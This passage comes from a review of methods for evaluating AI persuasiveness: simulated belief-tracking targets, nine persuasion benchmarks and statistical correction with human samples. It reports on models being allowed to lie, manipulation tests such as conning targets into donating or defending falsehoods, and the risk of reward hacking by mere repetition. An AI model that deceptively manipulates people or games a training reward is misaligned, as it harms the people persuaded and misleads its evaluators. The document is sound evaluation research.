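Chen and colleagues' simulated posters made many of the same mistakes about individual replies. Developers who test a model's persuasiveness usually want to compare it with other models, and a simulated reader's mistakes affect that comparison mainly if they favour one model's style. Most of these tests use a conversation rather than a single text. Researchers call the reader the target and the model that argues with it the persuader.

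Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded how people's beliefs changed during such a conversation. On their web platform, PersuasionTrace, participants from the United States discussed a claim with GPT-5, which argued against their starting position and was allowed to lie. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 at the start, after each of GPT-5's messages, and at the end.

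In 84 conversations about the claim "Social media are making people stupid", 44 participants ended an average of only 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 moved by 44 points on average, shifting early and then drifting partly back. The average over all 84 is 23 points, which is far from the average of either group. Simulated targets that change their stance too often, as those of Pohl and colleagues did after a single reading, would fail to reproduce the people who barely move.

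The two groups may not be distinct. The clustering method returns as many groups as the researcher requests, here two, and would have split even a smooth range of responses in two. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the total amount of movement largely determined who fell into which group.

### A target with linked beliefs

The researchers then built a simulated target that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs in a Bayesian network. The network is a set of statements joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how believing one statement affects belief in another. In the network for the social media claim, one arrow leads from the belief that algorithmic feeds shorten attention spans to the belief that this impairs people's thinking, and a second leads from that belief to the claim. Gemini 3 Flash proposed the statements and arrows for each of 27 claims, and a small Llama model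 estimated how a random American adult would answer them. Neither step used the participants' answers.

The target handles each message in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 mini splits the message into at most five claims. It rates how relevant each one is to each belief, whether it helps the persuader's case, and how much it appeals to logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. A formula updates the probabilities in the network.
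3. GPT-5.4 mini writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

For a claim that helps the persuader's case, the second step multiplies the odds of the belief by

1 + (φ / 3) × r × 2(p − 0.5)

Here r is how relevant the claim is to the belief and p is how clearly the claim supports the persuader's goal, both from 0 to 1. The term φ is the strength of the claim's appeals, weighted by how susceptible this target is to each kind.

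A simplified network might have one linked belief, that constant scrolling shortens attention spans. The target gives this belief a 50% chance. It would give the claim about social media a 66% chance if the belief were true and 34% if it were false, so it also starts at 50% on the claim. The persuader writes that large studies have found heavy users less able to follow a long text. If r, p and φ are all 0.9, the odds of the linked belief rise from 1 to 1.216, so its probability becomes 55%. Belief in the claim rises to 0.55 × 66% + 0.45 × 34%, or just under 52%. The target might then reply that this sounds plausible and ask whether the studies ruled out other causes.

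This rule conflicts in two ways with what Moore and colleagues found in people. First, only the persuader's messages change the network, and a message that helps the persuader's case moves belief towards the persuader. The target therefore can't drift back, as many participants did, unless the first step rates one of the persuader's own claims as harming its case. Second, people moved less when the persuader relied more on appeals to the speaker's credibility, both in a sample of 32 conversations and in an older dataset of 750. This is only a correlation, but in the formula such appeals can only strengthen a message or have no effect, and one of the three types of simulated target responds only to them.

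### Human-likeness and replay error

Moore and colleagues compared the Bayesian target with a plain language model and with a model that saw the linked beliefs in its prompt but had no update rule. The naive persuader in the last two rows below only repeats that the claim is true, or that it is false:

| Measure | Bayesian target | Plain model | Model shown the beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
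| Human-likeness (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Replay error | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not reported |
| Extra movement with a naive persuader | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | not reported |
| Naive persuader's rank among six | 6th | 2nd | 1st | not reported |

Another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind along with the target's belief reports. The scores measure how well a target matches the behavior GPT-5.4 rates as human-like. Real people scored only 80.0, slightly below the Bayesian target, although the difference wasn't significant.

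The 17-point lead over the plain model may also have little to do with Bayesian updating. The plain model gets a prompt of a few lines, with instructions only to reply and state a belief. The Bayesian target gets instructions to keep replies short, ask questions, and push back on arguments it finds weak, which alone could make its messages look more human. A fairer comparison would give the plain model the same writing instructions.

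Replay error is less circular because it uses people's beliefs. The 84 participants had also rated the linked beliefs before and after their conversations. Each simulated target started from one participant's beliefs and went through the conversation three times. The error combines how far the target was from the participant's final belief in the claim, their final linked beliefs, and the amount those linked beliefs had moved. The Bayesian target's error is only 0.0025 lower than the plain model's, a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal, and it covers a single claim.

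All three simulated targets had a lower error than the human benchmark, which uses one person's outcome to predict that of another who started with similar beliefs. This doesn't show that the targets are more humanlike than real people, because the test favors predictions near the average. If two people with similar starting beliefs end at 30 and 70, using either to predict the other gives an error of 40, while a simulated target that always ends at 50 is off by only 20 for both. The paper doesn't report the error of a target that never changes its beliefs, which would be a useful comparison.

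### A persuader that only repeats the claim

GPT-5 gave actual arguments, but the naive persuader moved the plain model 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did. It moved the Bayesian target 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about Internet censorship, GPT-5 left the plain model's belief almost unchanged, at 3%, while the naive persuader moved it to 92%.

The plain model's behaviour is hard to defend as a simulation of people, but the Bayesian target's better result follows largely from its design. The prompt for the first step excludes bare assertions from appeals to logic. A sentence such as "This proposition is true" also contains no emotion or credentials, so φ is close to zero and the odds hardly change. The test confirms that the rule works as intended, but it can't show that people respond the same way, because nobody tried the naive persuader on people.

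The same applies to the difference between arguing for and against a claim. The model shown the linked beliefs went from 1% to 93% when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 99% when GPT-5 argued the opposite. The Bayesian formula treats both directions alike, so it shows less of this bias. But people may well be easier to move in one direction on some topics, and on those topics the smallest difference wouldn't be the most realistic.

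### How the target changes the ranking

Moore and colleagues then had six persuaders argue with each simulated target, with 405 conversations per pairing. The six were the naive persuader, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5. The naive persuader beat the other five against the model shown the linked beliefs but came last against the Bayesian target. Gemini was much less persuasive against the Bayesian target than against the other two targets. Developers who trained a persuader against the plain model could therefore end up rewarding mere repetition, a case of the reward hacking that Band and colleagues tried to prevent.

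The rankings can't all match people's, but without a human ranking of the same persuaders we don't know which comes closest. Such a ranking would be affordable. The gap between the two groups of participants implies that people's belief changes have a standard deviation of at least 20 points. Researchers would therefore need at least 250 conversations per persuader to detect a 5-point difference between two persuaders with 80% power. Six persuaders would take 1,500 conversations, which would cost about $3,750 at the $2.50 per conversation that Moore and colleagues paid participants.

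A related experiment did include people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game in which the persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four facts about them. If it learns two particular facts it will prefer the persuader's proposal, but if it learns all four it will prefer another. In the harder version of the game, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants. The success rates in that version were:

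| Target | Human persuaders | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | 29% | 6% |
| People with assigned preferences | 34% | 51% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 43% |

People were clearly better than o3 at persuading the bot, which always made the best choice for its preferences given what it knew. Against human targets, o3 did at least as well as people, though neither difference in its favour was significant. Between the first two rows, o3 went from 23 points behind people to 17 points ahead. This 40-point change is much clearer than either of those differences, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 62 points if we treat the games as independent.

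The researchers also calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations that people with assigned preferences had. People gave in to o3 in 51% of the games, but the bot would have done so in 2%. People's choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and were better in 19% of games, so they hadn't simply been gullible. One reason for the gap is that the bot kept its first choice whenever two options looked equally good, while people could go along with the persuader without seeming to lose anything.

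The rational bot was much harder to sway with rhetoric than people were, but it favoured the wrong persuader. This weakens the case for judging a simulated target by its resistance to poor arguments.

Studies of AI agents completing tasks for a simulated user have found similar effects. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative.

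Checks of realism may miss errors that change a ranking. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed simulated users to excuse one agent's mistakes. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three published methods for scoring simulated users penalised the users for this bias. The researchers also compared six simulators, and the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the most faithful to real users.

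### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of target. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wherever a test needed a simulated target, GPT-4.1 mini played it, and wherever it needed a judge, they used GPT-4o. The last column shows how closely each ranking follows the models' general capability, which the researchers measured with a reasoning test and an instruction-following test:

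| Test | Persuader's task | Basis of the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social issue | Target's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Judge's preference | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Target's stated intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Scorer trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
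| Benign Request | Talk a resisting target into a harmless request | Judge's rating | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the target to say a codeword unawares | Games won | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the target into donating | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the target of a falsehood | Target's answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate | Other debaters' answers | not reported |

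Seven models each came first on at least one test. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured agreement between tests by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and averages zero if the orders are unrelated. They left out Mislead Debate because its results weren't reliable enough. The mean correlation between the other eight tests was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50. A correlation of 0.25 means that two tests put a random pair of models in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

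Noise explains little of the low correlation between tests. When the researchers split each test's items in half, the two halves ranked the models similarly, with reliabilities from 0.82 to 0.99, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the mean correlation only to 0.29. The tests mostly agree in ranking the smallest models as poor persuaders. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran themselves, but 0.00 among the five frontier models, which they accessed through the developers' services. Some drop is unsurprising because models of similar ability are harder to rank, but regulators care most about these frontier models.

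### Refusals, task type and capability

Some of the disagreement arises because models refuse certain tasks, and a refusal scores zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every game of MakeMeSay. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refused and empty attempts, the mean correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, and more than half of that rise came from excluding that model's MakeMeSay games.

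Indirect refusals are harder to count. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood it was supposed to defend. When it did defend one, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If its corrections convinced nobody of the falsehood, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 0.33. A model that always complied and had the median success rate would score 0.63, nearly twice as much, despite being less persuasive than GPT-5.6 Sol when both defended the falsehood. The 91% could overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability if it mostly defended the more believable falsehoods.

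A low score on such a test may therefore reflect good safeguards rather than a weak ability to persuade. The model could still be persuasive if someone removes the safeguards or finds a request that it doesn't refuse.

The type of task also seems to matter. The first five tests in the table count as rational persuasion, and their rankings had a mean correlation of 0.56. The rankings from the three reliable manipulation tests (MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim) were almost uncorrelated with one another (0.03) and with those from the first five (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the rational persuasion tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. But the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the eight tests, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. For the split by task type, the correction raised the p-value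 from 0.036 to 0.39.

General capability accounts for part of the agreement. Subjective Opinion ranks the models in almost the same order as the capability tests do, so it adds little information about persuasion as a separate skill. Removing the effect of capability lowered the mean correlation across all eight tests from 0.25 to 0.15. It also shrank the difference between rational and manipulative tasks by about two thirds. Excluding refusals had about the same effect on this difference.

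Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often models manipulate, rather than how well they persuade, and found even less agreement. The rankings of six models on five tasks, including bargaining and sales, had a mean correlation of 0.055.

### What a fixed target can show

The same model played the target in all nine tests, so differences between simulated readers can't explain why the tests disagree, and the main comparison can't show how much the choice of reader matters. However, Dementaviciute and colleagues also reran two of the tests on a smaller sample with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83. Repeating part of the same two tests with the original target gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the target made about as much difference as running the test again.

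That result seems to contradict PersuasionTrace, where a new target moved the naive persuader from first place to last, but the two studies used different kinds of targets. Both of Dementaviciute and colleagues' targets were ordinary prompted models, which may share the same errors, whereas the Bayesian target in PersuasionTrace follows a different rule. Dementaviciute and colleagues also tested fifteen persuaders that ranged from very weak to very strong, and almost any target will rank the weakest and strongest correctly. A ranking that stays the same when one language model replaces another as the target may still differ from the ranking people would produce.

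The instructions given to a simulated target can matter more than which model plays it. In Reduce Meat, GPT-4.1 mini played one person who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade, and the rankings of persuaders from the two roles had a correlation of −0.30. In Benign Request, it accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist, and a target that always gives in can't be used to rank persuaders. In the original versions of three of the tests, each model had to persuade a copy of itself, so a model that was hard to persuade looked like a weak persuader.

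Human checks are least common where these choices matter most. Dementaviciute and colleagues draw on an earlier review, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, which covers 30 automated methods from 27 papers. They report that researchers have compared only some of these methods with people. Agreement was strong for methods that score arguments but mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

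Their own study also has no human check on the simulated target's changes of belief in Subjective Opinion or False Claim, so a model could lead either ranking without being the most persuasive to people. Of the three tests with a model judge, only Rationale came with published human verdicts. GPT-4o matched 77% of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.62.

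## Using a human sample to correct simulated readers

GPT-4o matched human verdicts 77% of the time on the Rationale test. An evaluator who trusts it to judge new arguments because of this past agreement, without asking any people, is relying on informal validation. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploring ideas but not for confirming a claim about people. Confirming a claim requires statistical correction, which uses some human answers from every new study to estimate the model's error.

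### What past agreement can justify

Some researchers ask experts whether simulated answers look plausible, or check whether people can tell them apart from human ones. These checks are weak evidence that a simulated reader is accurate, because it may give a convincing explanation for raising its confidence from 50% to 70% after reading an article when the person it imitates would have stayed at 50%.

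Agreement with past experiments is stronger evidence. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. In two large collections of experiments, the sizes of simulated and human effects correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85. A model with that record will probably be roughly right about many similar experiments, and running it costs almost nothing.

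Even a model that predicted past experiments well can replace people in a new study only if two conditions hold. First, the model must not have seen those experiments in training, or its success may be partly memory. Of 53 studies in one review, only one compared a model with people on new scenarios. Second, the model's errors must not vary with whatever the researcher is comparing. In the simulation with 90% accurate labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A model's average success also doesn't show where it will fail. In the replication, the success rate fell from 77% to 42% for studies on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

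To confirm the second condition, a researcher would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

### Simulation as a pilot study

Using simulated readers before a human study carries less risk. Researchers could write a hundred versions of a health leaflet, have simulated readers pick the best five, and test those on people. If the simulated readers choose badly, the human test will show it.

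How much effort this saves depends on how often the models raise false alarms. In the replication of 156 experiments, models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose that ten of the hundred leaflets really change what people believe, and that the simulation flags 81% of those and 83% of the rest. It then flags about 8 effective leaflets and 75 ineffective ones, so about 10% of the flagged leaflets work, the same share as in the full hundred. Both rates are the highest observed, and the false-alarm rate varied by model. Some apparent false alarms may also be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect.

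Ranking the leaflets by the size of the simulated effect could work better, although Hullman and colleagues warn that such a ranking is less precise than it looks. In one set of simulated social situations, such as bargaining over a mug, 10 of 12 effects had the right direction. Both failures were among the smaller effects, and most effects in social science are small.

### Correcting an average

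Suppose an evaluator wants to know how confident people would be, on average, after reading 10,000 texts. The simulated reader reads all of them, and people read a random 200. The corrected estimate is

estimate = average of f over all N texts + average of (Y − f) over the n texts that people read

Here f is the simulated answer and Y is the human one. In expectation, the first term is the simulated mean and the second is the human mean minus the simulated mean, so they add up to the human mean. As long as people read a random subset, the estimate is unbiased however badly the simulated reader performs, though a worse simulated reader makes it less precise.

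If the simulated mean is 0.72 and the average difference on the 200 texts is −0.05, the estimate is 0.67. If human and simulated confidences both have a standard deviation of 0.2 and correlate at 0.626, as Claude's and the crowdworkers' did in the linguistic calibration study, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.626)) = 0.173. The standard error is then 0.173 / √200, or about 0.012. The simulated mean adds almost no error because it covers so many texts. The 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.69. Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported 0.72 with an interval of less than 0.01, which excludes the right answer.

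The 200 human answers alone would have given a standard error of 0.014, so the simulation helped only a little. It can help more if the evaluator gives it less weight:

estimate = Ȳ(n) + λ × (f̄(N) − f̄(n))

The bars stand for averages, over all N texts or over the n that people read. Suppose that on the 200 texts, people's answers averaged 0.68 and the simulated reader's averaged 0.73. The simulated average for all 10,000 texts is 0.72, so the 200 sounded slightly more confident than the full set, and the human average should come down a little. A weight λ of 1 lowers it to 0.67, as before, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulation out. This method applies prediction-powered inference, a general framework for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions, to a mean.

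When N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers and r is their correlation. The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_Y / σ_f, which gives

σ_Y² × (1 − r²) / n

Human answers alone have a variance of σ_Y² / n, so the simulation shrinks it by the factor 1 − r². At r = 0.626 the factor is 0.61, and each human label is worth 1 / 0.61, or about 1.6 labels. If Claude had agreed with crowdworkers as closely as they agreed with one another (r = 0.886), each label would have been worth about 4.7. The table applies the formula to other correlations from earlier studies. The last column assumes that human and simulated answers vary equally:

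| Simulated answers | r | Value of 100 human labels, best weight | Value of 100 human labels, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins' survey answers | 0.20 | 104 | 63 |
| Knowledge gained from science news | 0.26 | 107 | 68 |
| Claude's confidence after reading | 0.626 | 164 | 134 |
| As close as a second crowdworker | 0.886 | 465 | 439 |

With full weight and a correlation below 0.5, the simulation makes the estimate less precise than the human answers alone.

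Gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. For a simple mean, that gain implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. At that correlation, an unlimited number of simulated decisions would have raised the gain only to 14%. On two large social surveys, the gain was also at most 14%.

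Hullman and colleagues therefore ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate a model's bias would do just as well using those answers alone. 200 human readings cost $170 at the $0.85 per task that Band and colleagues paid. A sample of people alone would need about 329 readings, or $280, to match the precision of the best-weighted estimate. Saving $110 may not justify the extra complexity. The case for adding simulated readers is stronger when each human reading is expensive, as when a doctor has to read a clinical note, provided the correlation is as high.

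The method also requires a simulated reader that wasn't fitted to the same human answers. *KnowledgeGain*, for example, fitted its reader to its students' totals. Such fitting makes the differences between simulated and human answers too small on those texts, so the correction is too weak. An evaluator who compares two writing models also needs a random human sample for each. Applying one model's correction to the other's texts would be informal validation again, because it assumes that the simulated reader errs equally on both. Because the correction applies only to the average, it doesn't show which of the 10,000 readings were wrong, so it can't fix the rewards for individual paragraphs in training.

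A weight can only scale the simulated answers linearly. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends the method to nonlinear errors by first transforming the simulated answers, and applies it to simulated people in four real datasets.

### Why ECE is harder to correct

Prediction-powered inference works for means, regression coefficients and other quantities defined by setting an average to zero. It doesn't work for ECE, because ECE takes the absolute value of the gap in each bin before averaging, and the reader's own confidence determines which bin a text falls into.

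Suppose people's confidences run from 0.5 to 0.8 and are perfectly calibrated, while the simulated reader always reports 0.2 more. Then people's true ECE is zero and the simulated reader's is 0.20. The evaluator sorts the 200 texts that people read into ten bins of 20. With so few answers per bin, chance produces an average gap of about 0.08, so people's ECE in the sample is about 0.08. The simulated reader's stays near 0.20, because chance widens some of its gaps and narrows others. Correcting the ECE as if it were a mean gives 0.20 + (0.08 − 0.20) = 0.08, although people's true ECE is zero.

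The log score and the squared error of a forecast don't have this problem because they are averages over texts, so an evaluator can correct either one directly. The relevant r is then the correlation between the two readers' scores, which may differ from the 0.626 correlation between their confidences. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is also an average over texts, so the evaluator can correct an estimate of overall overconfidence.

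### Whether a model can take one person's place

The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues leaves out each person in turn and checks whether a model could take that person's place, but it doesn't correct anything. Suppose three people come away from a paragraph with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the simulated reader reports 0.75. When the first person is left out, the simulated reader's root-mean-square distance from the other two is 0.05 and the first person's is 0.16, so the simulated reader does better. It does slightly worse than the second person (0.11 against 0.10) and better than the third (0.11 against 0.16).

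Repeating this over all the texts gives two shares for each person: how often the model was closer to the others, and how often the person was. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin for cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. In their experiments, models almost always failed with margins below 0.05 and almost always passed with margins above 0.3.

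A biased model can still pass the test. Suppose that people's confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15 around each text's average, and a simulated reader always reports that average plus 0.05. When one person is left out of a panel of three, the simulated reader would be closer than that person to the other two about two thirds of the time, and it would pass easily with enough texts. Yet correcting 0.72 to 0.67 was meant only to remove a bias of this size. Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible model for numerical answers always returns the group's average, so varying as people do doesn't help a simulated reader pass.

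The original test needs the same people to label every item, which is impractical when each crowdworker reads only a few texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes. The model passes if disagreement can be shown to grow by less than 10%. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

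The result depended mostly on the task. Every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a persuasion dataset. Human agreement on that dataset was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. To pass, a model had to keep agreement above about 0.24 when it replaced one person in three, but the models lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

Omar and colleagues list two limitations of the test. It can't detect errors that models share with people, which is a drawback when the labels are supposed to be true but not when a simulated reader is supposed to make the same mistakes as people. Low human agreement is a bigger problem, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

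A model can pass the test with a whole group of people but fail with some of its subgroups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with the full pool of annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Omar and colleagues also propose a stricter version of the test that fails a model for making a panel agree too much. That version suits studies of how divided readers are, where a model that always gives the consensus answer would be misleading.

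### Human agreement as a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score a model could reach. Su, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LitArc-Bench*, show why this is a mistake. They had 81 adults in Beijing read literary excerpts in seven segments, and after each segment rate how pleasant, activated and in control they felt, from 1 to 9. For each of the 39 excerpts, they compared every reader's ratings with the average of the other readers, and GPT-5.6-sol's with the average of all readers:

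| Rating | Correlation: typical reader | Correlation: GPT-5.6-sol | MAE: typical reader | MAE: GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.516 | 0.725 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Activation | 0.274 | 0.607 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Control | 0.330 | 0.618 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

The model's correlations are well above the typical reader's, but this doesn't make it a better reader, because a single reader's ratings include personal reactions that the group average smooths out. If any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.25, one reader would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of ten others, while a model that captured only what readers have in common would reach 0.88. Su and colleagues therefore call the human figures reference distributions "rather than hard ceilings".

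On pleasantness, the model tracked changes in the group's ratings better than a typical reader did, but its MAE was larger than a typical reader's because its ratings were on average 0.7 points too low. A few human ratings would be enough to estimate and remove most of that offset.

Another ceiling is how consistently people repeat their own answers. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations of 1,000 people, built from long interviews, that predicted survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced their answers two weeks later. In a similar study with behavioural economics experiments, the figure was 88%. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an 85% score means the simulation got 68% right. Adjusting for people's inconsistency is fair, since no simulator can predict random changes of mind, but it hides how often the simulation was wrong.

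### Weaknesses of the human sample

Correcting a simulated reader brings its average closer to that of the people in the sample, even if they don't represent the wider population. All 81 readers in *LitArc-Bench* came from classes at one university, so a correction based on them would be little help in estimating what older or less educated readers believe. Researchers can reweight a convenience sample to resemble the population, but only on characteristics they have measured.

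Inattentive participants are a long-standing problem. NORC, a US research organisation, warns that real people who make little effort can look like fraudsters, and that strict exclusion may bias a sample by removing groups prone to lapses of attention. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that attention checks also do little to detect language models, which reliably follow complex instructions.

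Workers who answer with a language model are a particular problem here because they can make a simulated reader look more human than it is. If a share q of the 200 "human" readings comes from a model that reads as the simulated reader does, the measured difference shrinks from −0.05 to −0.05 × (1 − q). The estimate hardly changes when q is 1%, but it rises from 0.67 to 0.69 when q is 41%. That error is nearly two standard errors, and collecting more readings wouldn't reduce it. The correlation would also rise, making the result appear more precise than it is.

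Recent measurements of q vary widely. The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to the 712,930 submissions those people had made to studies on the recruitment website Prolific. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys. They combined five tests, such as typing patterns and hidden instructions that only a machine would read, and measured false alarms by testing people in person. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared about 50 participants from Prolific with about 50 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

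| Study | Measure | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% | |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Observed workers who had ever used it in a study | 68% | |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed an AI test (2.4% in person) | 6% | 41% |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Participants flagged for using a language model | 8% | 84% |

Much of the variation comes from differences between platforms. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* likewise found little sign of AI agents except on MTurk, where the rate was 16%, and traced those answers mostly to old-fashioned scripted bots. The task matters too. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a crowdwork task in which up to 24% of participants used a language model even though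 the researchers had asked them not to. Sehgal and colleagues attribute such high rates to tasks where using a model is tempting, such as summarising scientific texts. Their own rate of 1% could be too low, because most of their participants also used other AI services. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all of their participants used ChatGPT every week.

An average of 1% is reassuring, but the rate may be higher in studies of readers, because help from ChatGPT was more common in longer studies and reading a text takes time. Also, 5% of workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. A panel of ten crowdworkers has about a 40% chance of including at least one of these heavy users, who could then supply a tenth of the labels.

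AI-generated answers in a human sample can change the results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people they surveyed in person. When they removed the respondents who failed an AI test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Detection is harder when people consult a chatbot and then enter the answer themselves. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which they had made a payment decision in studies known to forbid AI. A reader who only has to type "0.7" leaves almost no typing pattern to analyse. For such a task, having some people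 read the texts under supervision would provide a cleaner sample. Researchers could also use it to check whether the online readers' answers are suspiciously close to the simulated ones.
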